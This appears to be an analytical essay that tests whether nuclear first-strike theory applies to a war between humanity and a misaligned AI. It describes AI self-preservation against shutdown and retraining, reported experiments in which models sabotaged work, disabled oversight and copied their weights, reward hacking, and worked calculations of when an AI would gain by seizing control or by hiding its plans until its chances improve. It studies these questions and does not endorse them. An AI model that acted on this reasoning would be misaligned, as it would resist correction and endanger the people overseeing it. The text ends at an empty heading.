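# Where Nuclear First-Strike Theory Fails for a Conflict Between AI and Humanity

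## What nuclear first-strike theory says and assumes

First-strike theory is the part of nuclear strategy that explains how two rivals who both prefer peace can end up at war because each fears the other will attack first. American strategists worked it out in the late 1950s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Some writers now use the same reasoning to predict conflict between humanity and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its developers or humanity want it to have.

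Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it for lessons about governing AI. A common criticism of these works is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear idea does not work for AI. This requires knowing the nuclear idea in some detail, including its assumptions.

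### The burglar and the game

The theory's best-known statement is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Schelling asked whether two rational players could become victims of what each expects the other to expect. The paper reappeared as a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

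First-strike theory begins with the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder suspects him of being about to shoot, and so on without end. Each suspicion is a reason to fire first, and each man could honestly call it self-defence.

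Schelling modeled this as a game between two sides, each of which can attack or wait. Each outcome gives each side a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that side. If both wait, there is peace and each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets h and the victim gets −h. If both attack at once, each gets 0, representing an even chance of winning or losing. The first-strike advantage, or how much better a side does by striking first than by being struck first, is therefore 2h. If h is less than 1, neither side has a reason to attack a rival that is certain to wait.

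However, neither side is certain to wait. Schelling gives each side some probability, P, of attacking even when it should not. Its leaders may be irrational, its real preferences may differ from what everyone supposed, or somebody may launch the bombers by mistake. Schelling makes the simplifying assumption that both sides know P, which lets him isolate the question of whether a known danger creates further danger once each side starts to reason about the other.

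Take one side's choice, supposing that the other means to wait. If this side attacks, it catches its rival waiting with probability 1 − P and gets h; otherwise both attack and it gets 0. Attacking is worth (1 − P)h. If it waits, it enjoys peace with probability 1 − P and suffers a surprise attack with probability P, so waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph. Waiting is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h.

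The right-hand side equals h − Ph. The term Ph then drops out of both sides, and what remains is

P < 1 − h.

Peace lasts only while each side puts the chance of an unprovoked attack by the other below 1 − h. When there is more to gain from surprise, this threshold is lower, so less suspicion is enough to start a war. The threshold takes this simple form only if the attacker's gain equals the victim's loss. Schelling gives a longer condition for two sides whose payoffs differ.

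With h = 0.5, the limit is 0.5. At P = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both sides wait. At P = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Schelling's figures differ slightly because he also counts the chance that a side's own decision to wait will go wrong. His figures for one side, when the two sides are equally prone to error, are as follows.

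| Choices | P = 0 | P = 0.2 | P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| This side attacks, the other waits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| This side waits, the other attacks | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At P = 0.2 this is an assurance game, in which each side does best to wait if it trusts the other and to attack if it does not. It has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In one both sides wait, and in the other both attack. Schelling assumes that two sides who can see that peace is best for both will settle on it. At P = 0.8 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is then best for each side whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is war, though both would prefer mutual peace. The prizes of war and peace are the same in both cases, and only the level of suspicion differs.

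One dangerous side is enough to make both sides attack. If the chance of an unprovoked attack is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, the second side attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

The burglar story suggests that small fears feed on each other until somebody shoots. Schelling set out to show rational players doing the same, but his basic game doesn't produce this spiral. Both sides attack if P is over the limit for at least one of them. Otherwise, neither has anything further to fear, however many rounds of "he thinks that I think" they go through. A version in which the players take turns was also all-or-nothing. The historian Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes this as a disappointment to Schelling, who then dropped the game for a model in which each side keeps adjusting the sensitivity of its warning system. That later model, unlike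 the basic game, supports the popular idea of a runaway spiral of mutual fear.

### Greed, fear and timing

Everything so far assumes that h is below 1. If h exceeds 1, a side prefers a successful surprise attack to peace. Against a rival who waits, attacking yields h and waiting yields 1. Against a rival who attacks, attacking yields 0 and waiting yields −h. Attacking is therefore better whatever the rival does, even at P = 0, and the choice doesn't depend on fear.

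Surprise can fail, though. Suppose it succeeds only with probability Q, and that a failed attempt leaves the two sides fighting on even terms, at 0. The expected gain from attacking a rival who waits falls from h to Qh, and the condition for peace becomes

P < 1 − Qh.

If h = 1.5 and a surprise attack is certain to work, peace is impossible. If surprise works only half the time, attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.75, and peace lasts as long as each side thinks the chance of an unprovoked attack is below 0.25. Two powers that would each gain from winning a war can therefore remain at peace, provided neither can be sure that a surprise attack would work.

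Schelling concluded from this that a side may even do better by giving up some of its own capacity for surprise. In one of his cases, h is again 0.5, an erratic side has a 0.6 chance of attacking without cause, and its steadier rival has a 0.2 chance. The steadier side gets 0.2 from attacking and 0.1 from waiting, so it attacks. The erratic side knows this and attacks as well, and both end up with 0. If the steadier side loses its ability to surprise anyone, attacking brings it nothing and waiting is still worth 0.1, so it waits. The erratic side can see this and no longer has to strike in self-defence, so the steadier side ends up with 0.1 instead of 0. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Giving up a capability reassures the other side only if that side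 can see the loss.

A side in this game may therefore attack out of greed or fear, and the two motives call for quite different remedies. A greedy side prefers winning to peace, and can be stopped by making victory unlikely or very damaging to it. A fearful side would rather have peace but doubts that the other will keep it. Reassurance can prevent an attack from fear but does nothing about greed. Threats work against a greedy side, but they may backfire against a frightened one because it already fears the other's ability to carry them out by surprise.

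Fear also differs in its timing. Preemption means attacking because the other side's attack seems imminent, while prevention means attacking because the other side is expected to be stronger later. Schelling's game covers only preemption, because neither side grows stronger or weaker over time. A small change to the arithmetic, which is not Schelling's own, accounts for prevention. A side that expects to decline values peace at less than 1, because its position will worsen during peace. If v is the value it places on peace, the same comparison as before gives P < 1 − h/v. With h = 0.5 and v = 0.6, the tolerable chance of attack drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. If v falls below h, the side attacks even when it has no fear of an imminent strike.

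Strategists of the time saw that motives like these could mix. Albert Wohlstetter, also at RAND, listed reasons why Soviet leaders might one day consider a first strike the smaller risk. These were fear of an American attack, a disastrous defeat in a limited war, and the loss of satellite states, with revolt perhaps spreading to Russia itself. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), printed in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, treats deterrence as a matter of comparative risks. It depends on how an attack compares with the attacker's other options at that moment.

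### Why survivable weapons calm both sides

In the nuclear case, the value of Q depends largely on hardware. A surprise attack succeeds if it destroys the weapons the victim would have used in reply, which depends on where those weapons are and how well their owner has protected them. Wohlstetter studied this vulnerability and rejected the view, held by most people who wrote about nuclear weapons in the 1950s, that neither side would dare to attack once both had them. He thought this view was comfortable but rested on confusing the power to strike first with the power to make a second strike, which is retaliation with the forces that survive an attack.

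The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs deter only if they arrive. If the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Survival was also only one of six requirements, all of which a retaliatory force had to meet. It had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation.

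If both sides can destroy each other's forces by moving first, each is like a gunfighter in a Western whose only reasonable hope of staying alive is to shoot first, even if he bears no grudge. Vulnerable weapons therefore give both sides a reason to strike early, because the enemy can hope to destroy them and their owner has to use them or lose them. Wohlstetter made this point about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was preparing to station with its European allies. The missiles could do great damage if launched first, but they could hardly be expected to survive an attack, since they would sit close to the Soviet Union, probably without shelters strong enough to resist bombs. A Soviet planner would see them as a sign that the Americans meant to strike first, whatever the Americans actually intended, and Wohlstetter concluded that the missiles might provoke the war they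 were supposed to deter.

Weapons that can survive an attack have the opposite effect. Their owner gains nothing by rushing to launch, and the enemy gains little by attacking, because the owner will still retaliate. In the game, Q falls towards zero and the limit 1 − Qh rises towards 1, so even a very suspicious side does better to wait. A situation in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when war looks possible, is called crisis stability.

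The argument led Schelling to conclusions that ran against ordinary ideas of disarmament. Americans, he wrote, should perhaps hope that nobody ever finds a good way to detect missile submarines, including Soviet ones, because an enemy who feels safe has one less reason to strike. He also calculated how many missiles a successful first strike would take. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to cut it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800; if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore make a successful first strike harder and cheating on a treaty less rewarding. Schelling warned that this model of a missile duel was too simple to be a strong argument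 for arms races.

Once both sides have forces that can survive an attack, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning that each can badly hurt the other even after being struck. Schelling likened this to the old custom of exchanging hostages, except that each side holds the other's population at risk without anyone having to leave home. More than a decade earlier, in 1946, Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, had written that the first step in American security was to guarantee "the possibility of retaliation in kind". RAND's history of its deterrence research includes the passage.

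Survivable forces also gave their owner time to check whether an alarm was real. In the 1950s the United States guarded against surprise attack mainly by preparing to launch quickly. Wilson recounts that by October 1957 the commander of the US bomber force was putting up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. That made the bombers harder to catch on the ground, but it also created a danger that they would take off because of a false alarm. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how such a mistake might lead to war: American bombers set out in error, Soviet bombers take off in response, the two fleets sight each other over the Arctic, and each concludes that war has begun. Wohlstetter proposed a rule he called "fail-safe", under which bombers sent up on a warning turn back unless they receive a definite order to go on. A lost radio message then means only that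 a few aircraft drop out of the retaliation, whereas if bombers went on unless recalled, it might start a war. Fail-safe does not work for missiles, which nobody could reliably call back. The better protection for them is a force that can survive an attack, so that its owner can wait before launching.

Schelling's game and Wohlstetter's argument about hardware began as separate pieces of work. Wilson shows that analysts at RAND had already made the case for protecting retaliatory forces when Schelling wrote, and that Wohlstetter and others attached Schelling's word "stability" to policies they had settled on for other reasons. The two are compatible, but neither depends on the other. Two parties could fear each other in the way the game describes without having anything like a protected missile force, and then only Schelling's half of the theory would be useful to them.

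### The main conclusions

This work led to five conclusions. No nuclear war has tested them, so they rest on the reasoning above and on experience running nuclear forces in peacetime.

1. Vulnerability invites attack. Weapons that cannot survive a first strike tempt the enemy to destroy them and their owner to use them early.
2. Fear alone can cause war, even between two sides that both prefer peace.
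3. Survivable retaliation deters a first strike.
4. Blunting one's own capacity for surprise, where the other side can see it, can help both sides.
5. Better warning helps against surprise, but false alarms are dangerous.

### What the theory assumes

The strategists could leave unstated many assumptions that were plainly true, or nearly true, of the two superpowers. Five of these assumptions matter most.

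- There are two sides, and each is a unitary actor, a party that decides and acts as one, with a single set of goals. Schelling knew that this was a simplification. He wrote that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be present, and he remarked in passing that a body which decides by vote can behave differently from a single player.
- The two sides have comparable forces. The basic game gives them identical payoffs, and the gunfight is frightening because either man can kill the other.
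- An attack is over, or at least decided, within minutes or hours. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel that advised the US government, wanted American bombers on an alert of 7 to 22 minutes. A side with that little time cannot investigate, negotiate or build new defences.
- Everyone can recognise an attack when it comes. A RAND study of first-strike stability defined a first strike as a large-scale nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland, which is hard to miss. A radar signal may be ambiguous for some minutes, but nobody would mistake the arrival of the warheads for something else, or be in much doubt about who had sent them.
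- War ruins both sides if the victim can still retaliate. Wohlstetter would not grant even this without argument. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered, he pointed out, and an attacker who expected to lose many fewer than that might decide that the price was bearable.

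## The view that the theory carries over to AI and humanity

Some writers think AI and humanity resemble the two superpowers closely enough for first-strike theory to apply. Each side could disable the other, neither can be sure what the other intends, and whoever moves first has an advantage. If that is right, AI and humanity could go to war for the reasons Schelling gave, even if both would be better off at peace.

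### Von Neumann's argument with the names changed

Ahrenbach's *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War*, posted in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gives the simplest version of this view. He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, would have to destroy humanity to survive. The AGI in his argument has the goal of preserving itself and a filter meant to block any action that would destroy humanity. The filter is only probably reliable, so humans cannot be sure that the AGI is safe, and the AGI knows this. It also knows that humans want to survive, and Ahrenbach reasons that they will be forced to destroy anything that puts them at risk. Each side can wait or destroy the other. In the equilibrium he finds, the first mover destroys its rival, so an AGI that wants to survive has to move first.

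Another user replied that replacing the AI with the Soviet Union and humanity with the United States basically gives you John von Neumann's case for a nuclear first strike. Von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, expected the Soviet Union to build a nuclear arsenal and thought war would then be inevitable, so he wanted the United States to attack before it had one. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow," he said in 1950, "I say why not today?" No nuclear war followed, and the user asked what von Neumann had missed and whether Ahrenbach had missed the same thing.

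Ahrenbach answered that the missing factor was mutually assured destruction, helped by treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought it would be much harder to build something similar into relations between people and an AGI, and that the best move was not to build AGI at all. The other user agreed about the missing factor but argued that von Neumann had stopped at one terrible equilibrium in one game, when a small change to the game made a much less deadly outcome possible. In that user's view, a first strike had a negative expected payoff once each side had a second-strike force and a commitment to use it. Ahrenbach conceded that his argument would be stronger if he could prove that his equilibrium was the only one, and that, unless he assumed the AI would definitely win, the two sides might be unable to destroy each other.

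In Schelling's game, the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each side cares only about survival, so that survival has a payoff of 1, destruction −1, and a fight on even terms 0. These are Schelling's payoffs with h = 1, because surviving alone is worth as much as surviving in peace. The limit 1 − h is then zero, so the slightest suspicion is enough to start a war, and Ahrenbach's conclusion follows. But if a surprise attack works only with probability Q, the limit rises to 1 − Q. Each side can then tolerate a 10% chance that the other will attack if Q = 0.9, and an 80% chance if Q = 0.2. The limit rises further if either side benefits at all from the other's continued existence, since peace is then worth more than survival alone.

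Retaliation was already an obstacle to a first strike in 1950, before either side had missile submarines. *Background For War*, an article in Time magazine that year, considered a plan to bomb the factories where the Soviet Union made its atomic weapons. American bombers were unlikely to find the finished bombs, of which there were probably between 10 and 60. Meanwhile the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, which was worth more to the Soviet leaders than all the targets in Russia that the Americans could destroy. Time concluded that preventive war would be a blunder even in purely military terms. The Soviet Union's main means of striking back was an army, so a victim can retaliate without the attacker's kind of weapon if it has some other means that the attack will not remove.

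Von Neumann's argument also differs from Ahrenbach's in timing. Von Neumann recommended prevention, because the United States was ahead and expected to lose its lead. Ahrenbach's AI acts on something closer to preemption, because it expects humans to move against it. Von Neumann's nearest equivalent today would be someone who wants to shut AI down before it grows too strong to stop. Ahrenbach's advice not to build AGI is a peaceful version of the same idea.

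### A prisoner's dilemma by default

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a *Virginia Law Review* article by a law professor and a philosopher, gives the fullest statement of this view. It traces the conflict to property law.

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that their abilities are roughly human-level, with a wide margin either way. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. They exclude weaker systems, which humans can reliably switch off, and systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity, which might have nothing to fear from attacking.

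People who hold this view expect AI and humanity to have conflicting goals because developers do not give an AI its goals directly. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the AI may learn a goal that fits the rewards but that its developers did not intend. In one case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

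Under present law, a company owns the AI it builds and may alter or delete it at will. Any work the AI does towards its own goals is a loss to the company. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company will want to retrain or replace even a partly misaligned system, just as software companies retire old versions of their products. The AI has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals after it is shut down. If it resists, the police, the courts and perhaps the armed forces will side with the company, so the AI has reason to regard a large part of humanity as its opponent. The company gets all the benefits of the shutdown but bears only a small part of the risk that the AI will retaliate, so it has too little reason to be careful.

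Some evidence supports the first step, that an AI may resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable their oversight, or copied what they took to be their own weights to another server. Salib and Goldstein rely on a game-theoretic model for the separate question of whether an AI would go on to attack humanity at large.

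They treat humans as one player and AIs as another, and each can "attack" or "ignore". A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing theirs. A side that ignores the other pursues its own projects without trying to disempower it. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
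|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same holds for humans. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual attack, which leaves the two sides with 2,000 in total instead of the 6,000 they would have if they ignored each other.

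The exact figures do not matter, but their order does, and it rests on four assumptions.

- A successful attacker gains the resources that the loser would have used. This is why 5,000 is more than 3,000.
- Attacks are costly. They use up weapons, cause collateral damage and expose the attacker to a counterattack, so a one-sided attack leaves a total of 5,000 where peace leaves 6,000.
- Offence has the advantage over defence. A side does better by fighting than by waiting for the blow, so 1,000 is more than 0.
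- Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack, which is why the total falls to 2,000.

Salib and Goldstein consider the stakes high because they expect each side to try to disempower the other permanently. Each has reason to do so because a limited attack would leave the victim able to regroup. If an AI killed one chief executive to prevent its own shutdown, a much larger group of people would retaliate. Humans who disabled a misaligned AI only temporarily could also expect it to retaliate. Ordinary legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects to lose everything if humans get their way.

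Salib and Goldstein refer to the nuclear literature on first and second strikes, and note that one could question the need for an all-out attack if neither side could credibly threaten a devastating second strike. An attacker that didn't fear a counterattack could stop at a limited attack. This is consistent with Wohlstetter, who expected retaliation to keep the peace only where the retaliatory forces would survive an attack. The game has no such forces. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets 0.

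This game differs from Schelling's in why the players attack. Suppose the AIs believe that humans will attack with probability q. Attacking is then worth 5,000 − 4,000q to them and ignoring is worth 3,000 − 3,000q, so they gain 2,000 − 1,000q by attacking. That gain is 2,000 if they are certain that humans will leave them alone and only 1,000 if they are certain that humans will attack, so their incentive is strongest when they have nothing to fear. Schelling's householder and burglar would each prefer that the burglar leave unharmed, and either would shoot only out of fear. Here both sides are motivated by greed and would rather attack even if they were certain the other would not, so reassurance cannot remove the motive.

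Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could instead be an assurance game or a game of chicken. Small changes to the payoffs are enough to produce either. If retaliation or losses suffered in winning reduce the gain from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500, the game becomes an assurance game, which is Schelling's predicament. Peace is then the best outcome for both sides, and each does better by attacking only if the chance that the other will attack is above one in three. If instead the payoff for a mutual attack falls from 1,000 to −1,000, with the rest of the original table unchanged, the game becomes chicken, in which a fight is the worst outcome for both sides and each wants to attack only if the other will give way.

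Salib and Goldstein give two reasons for choosing the prisoner's dilemma. It is a common model of life without law, including among humans, and it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test for their proposed remedy, which is to give AIs rights to make contracts and own property so that peace becomes worth more than victory. But the difficulty of escaping the game is not evidence that humans and AIs would be in it. That depends on whether a one-sided attack is worth more than peace, which Salib and Goldstein assume.

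Their conclusion can be defended without this assumption. Companies already routinely retrain and retire AI systems, and each of these acts is an attack under the broad definition. Soviet planners had to wonder whether their rival might one day strike, but a misaligned AI can expect that its developers will almost certainly try to remove its goals if they discover them. In the assurance version above, the AI attacks once it puts the chance of a human attack above a third, and a realistic AI might put it close to 1. Such an AI could strike first without any greed. This is the best argument for carrying the nuclear theory over to AI. But the definition puts ordinary retraining in the same category as an attempt to wipe out a species. An AI that would fight to prevent its extermination might not think retraining worth a war, especially one it could lose.

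### When takeover would pay

Whether an AI would take that risk depends on what it expects from each option. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) calculates these expectations for a single AI that can either remain under human oversight or seize control permanently. The paper is useful because it replaces a payoff like 5,000 with quantities that readers can vary and debate.

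Time runs in steps. The AI earns a reward of r for every step in which it operates, and r can be set at 1. A discount factor, γ, measures how much it values the future, so that a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.99 the AI is far-sighted, and a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third of its full value. While the AI remains under oversight, humans shut it down with probability p at each step, after which it earns nothing. If it confronts them it pays a one-off cost, C, and nobody can ever shut it down again. The two courses are worth

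- under oversight: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))
- after takeover: γr / (1 − γ) − C.

In Saklakov's main example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the AI has a 1% chance p of not surviving each step under oversight. Together, these multiply the value of reward by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 for each step of delay, so the AI can expect 1 / 0.0199, or about 50.25 units of reward. After a takeover, only γ applies, and the AI can expect 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 units before costs. It therefore gains by confronting humans if the cost is below about 48.75 units, the equivalent of nearly 49 steps of work.

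A less patient AI would accept a much smaller loss to take over. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, takeover is worth 9 and oversight about 5.26, so the AI would confront humans only if the confrontation lost it less than about 3.74. With γ = 0.5, it would not confront them even if it lost nothing by doing so and faced a 50% risk of shutdown per step. However, developers who want AI for long projects need it to care about distant results. Nor does the AI need extraordinary patience if confrontation involves no loss, since any discount factor above about 0.91 is enough at a 1% risk of shutdown per step.

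Saklakov then brings in the humans, who can trust the AI or preempt it by shutting it down. If the AI would gain or lose nothing by confrontation, humans who know this will not trust it. They try to shut it down, the AI fights, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. If the AI would lose by confrontation, both sides can safely leave each other alone. Schelling had reached a similar result, in which one dangerous side is enough to make both attack. Saklakov adds that humans might preempt even an AI with no wish to fight, if they could not tell that it was harmless. This could be hard to tell, because working out a complex agent's best plan can take an impractical amount of computation. But that is a worst-case result, and a particular AI may be easier to check.

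The AI in this model resembles Schelling's frightened householder more than the players in Salib and Goldstein's game do. If it faced no risk of shutdown (p = 0), it would leave humans alone, because oversight would be worth 100 and takeover at most 99, since the AI earns nothing in the step it spends taking over. This is a problem for Saklakov's result about equilibrium. He holds p fixed, so the AI still faces a 1% risk at every step even when humans have chosen to trust it. If trusting the AI meant not shutting it down, peace would be an equilibrium and the game would be an assurance game. Saklakov could reply that no company could credibly promise this, because it will eventually want to replace the AI with a better one, even if it doesn't fear the AI at all.

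A more serious limitation is that Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. He does so to keep the analysis simple, but it removes the question on which nuclear deterrence turned. Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability s, that it costs nothing to make, and that an AI that fails is shut down and earns nothing more. Confrontation is then worth 99s, and it beats oversight only if

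99s > 50.25, or s > 0.508.

The AI gains by rebelling only if its chance of success is above 51%. If it also loses 20 units by trying, whether or not it succeeds, it needs a chance of about 71%. This calculation uses Saklakov's figures but is not in his paper, and s plays much the same part in it as Q does in Schelling's game. A far-sighted, misaligned AI with no scruples about harming people would still stay under oversight if it thought its chances were no better than even.

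The required chance depends heavily on how often humans shut AIs down. In the figures below, γ stays at 0.99 and making the attempt does not itself lower the AI's payoff.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying under oversight | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1% |

An AI that expects to run for a long time will rebel only if it is nearly sure of winning, while one that expects to be shut down at the next step has almost nothing to lose and will rebel even with a one-in-a-hundred chance. When frightened humans respond to a suspicious AI by threatening to shut it down more readily, they make rebellion more attractive to it, which gives them more reason to be frightened. Saklakov mentions that expecting an imminent human attack would strengthen the AI's incentive to rebel, but he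 leaves this effect out of his model. Schelling looked for this runaway spiral, but his basic game did not produce it.

The calculation may make the AI look safer than it is, partly because it assumes that an AI that fails gets no second chance. If humans did not notice a failed attempt and oversight continued unchanged, even a few percent chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. Deterrence therefore depends on humans being able to detect an attempt as well as defeat it.

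The other assumption is that the AI's chances never improve. Saklakov notes that his analysis would become more complicated if waiting made takeover easier, as it would for an AI growing more capable. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of success now and expects a 90% chance in twenty steps. Attacking at once is worth about 40 units, staying under oversight for good about 50, and waiting twenty steps before attacking about 76, even after allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. Doubts about success would make this AI postpone its attack but not abandon it. Humans who understood this would have von Neumann's motive for striking early, and the AI's good behaviour in the meantime would not prove them wrong.

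## The view that a strong enough AI would have nothing to fear

An AI that keeps postponing its attack until its chances improve may eventually become certain to win. Some writers think first-strike theory stops applying at that point. In Schelling's example, a householder shoots a burglar because the burglar might kill him. An AI that humans could not hurt would not have that reason to strike first, though it might still do terrible harm because of its goals rather than out of fear.

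### Ants and people

Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies theories of war between states to AI, but only to AI with roughly human-level power. A much weaker AI would pose little risk. A dramatically stronger one would have no need to consider what humans were planning. Strategic models, he writes, "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap in power widens.

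Salib and Goldstein limit their prisoner's dilemma in the same way, to a middle tier they call moderate power. This tier excludes low-power AI, such as GPT-4, which humans can reliably control, and high-power AI, which may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. The middle tier is wide because even an AI less intelligent than a person can copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

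The tiers measure power over humanity, not intelligence. Salib and Goldstein think that even a superintelligent AI, one far cleverer than any person, might not reach the top tier if human work were still valuable to it. An AI with nothing to fear or lose must therefore be both safe from humans and able to do without them. An AI that was sure to win a war might still need people to run its power stations, and one that needed nobody might still be vulnerable to a determined attack.

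### Why haste stops paying

Schelling's arithmetic shows what happens to fear when one side is certain to win. Suppose that peace is worth v to the AI and victory is worth w, and that the AI wins whoever attacks first. If it attacks, it gets w whatever the humans do. If it waits, it enjoys peace with probability 1 − P, and with probability P the humans attack, lose, and leave it with w. Waiting is better when

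(1 − P)v + Pw > w,

which simplifies to v > w. The chance of a human attack, P, has dropped out. The AI attacks if it prefers victory to peace and otherwise leaves humans alone, however suspicious of them it is.

A strong AI has reason to fear humans only to the extent that they can do damage. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to the AI and victory 0.9, and that a surprise attack by humans would lower the value of its victory to 0.89. The AI then does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above about 91%. In Schelling's game between equals, where a successful surprise attack is also worth 0.9 but being surprised is worth 0, the limit is only 10%.

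An AI in no danger of shutdown could still rebel. The AI in Saklakov's model would prefer to stay under oversight if it were in no such danger, but only because it earns the same reward before and after a takeover. If taking over raised its reward from 1 to 1.1 per step, takeover would be worth 108.9, compared with 100 for permanent, perfectly safe oversight. The AI would then rebel even if it were safe, so promising never to shut it down would not stop it.

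Humans would also have no reason to strike first, since they would lose either way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the only chance to stop a superintelligence would be before it became one. During that period, humans might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to try to shut it down. Both could then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. This is Schelling's problem, which on this view would arise as the AI approached superintelligence.

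Rendall and colleagues' main worry about superintelligence itself is that it could harm people as a by-product, for example by using up resources they need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose hill engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric project. The engineers have nothing against ants. But people leave most anthills alone, so we can't infer from the comparison how often a powerful AI would find humanity in its way.

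### What the classic argument takes for granted

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks what would have to be true for an AI to try to take over the world and be rational in doing so. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, and care about them over a long enough period for a takeover to be of use. Even then, it has to prefer its best plan for takeover to its best peaceful alternative. That choice depends on five factors:

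- how satisfied the AI would be with the peaceful alternative
- how much it would value the world it controlled after a successful takeover
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it.

Carlsmith applies this list to what he calls the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. He concludes that the argument depends very heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success, by many different methods. If that is true, most of the list hardly matters. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed can ignore what would happen if it failed. If it also has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that avoids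 whatever it objects to. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough reason for it to take over.

Bostrom's example of an AI told to make at least one paperclip shows how slight the preference can be. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that this makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made its paperclip, and an attempted takeover has a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. The attempt would lower the chance that the AI ends up with a paperclip from 99.9% to 99% at best.

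Once takeover is difficult, the details of the AI's motives start to matter. If it could win only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, developers might prevent a takeover by training it to object to hacking and deception. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might sometimes be enough. The state of the world after a takeover matters too. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom but not the wasteland left by the bombing needed to conquer it.

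This doesn't show that a weaker AI would be safe. A reader of Carlsmith's post replied that a misaligned AI would probably share almost none of our values and see almost no value in its best peaceful alternative. Such an AI has little to lose and may gamble on a poor chance of winning, much like one that expects humans to shut it down at the next step. Carlsmith accepts that very powerful AIs may be the main danger in the end, but he thinks the incentives of weaker ones still matter, partly because humans could use the weaker AIs' work to prepare for the more powerful ones.

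### What humans would have left to bargain with

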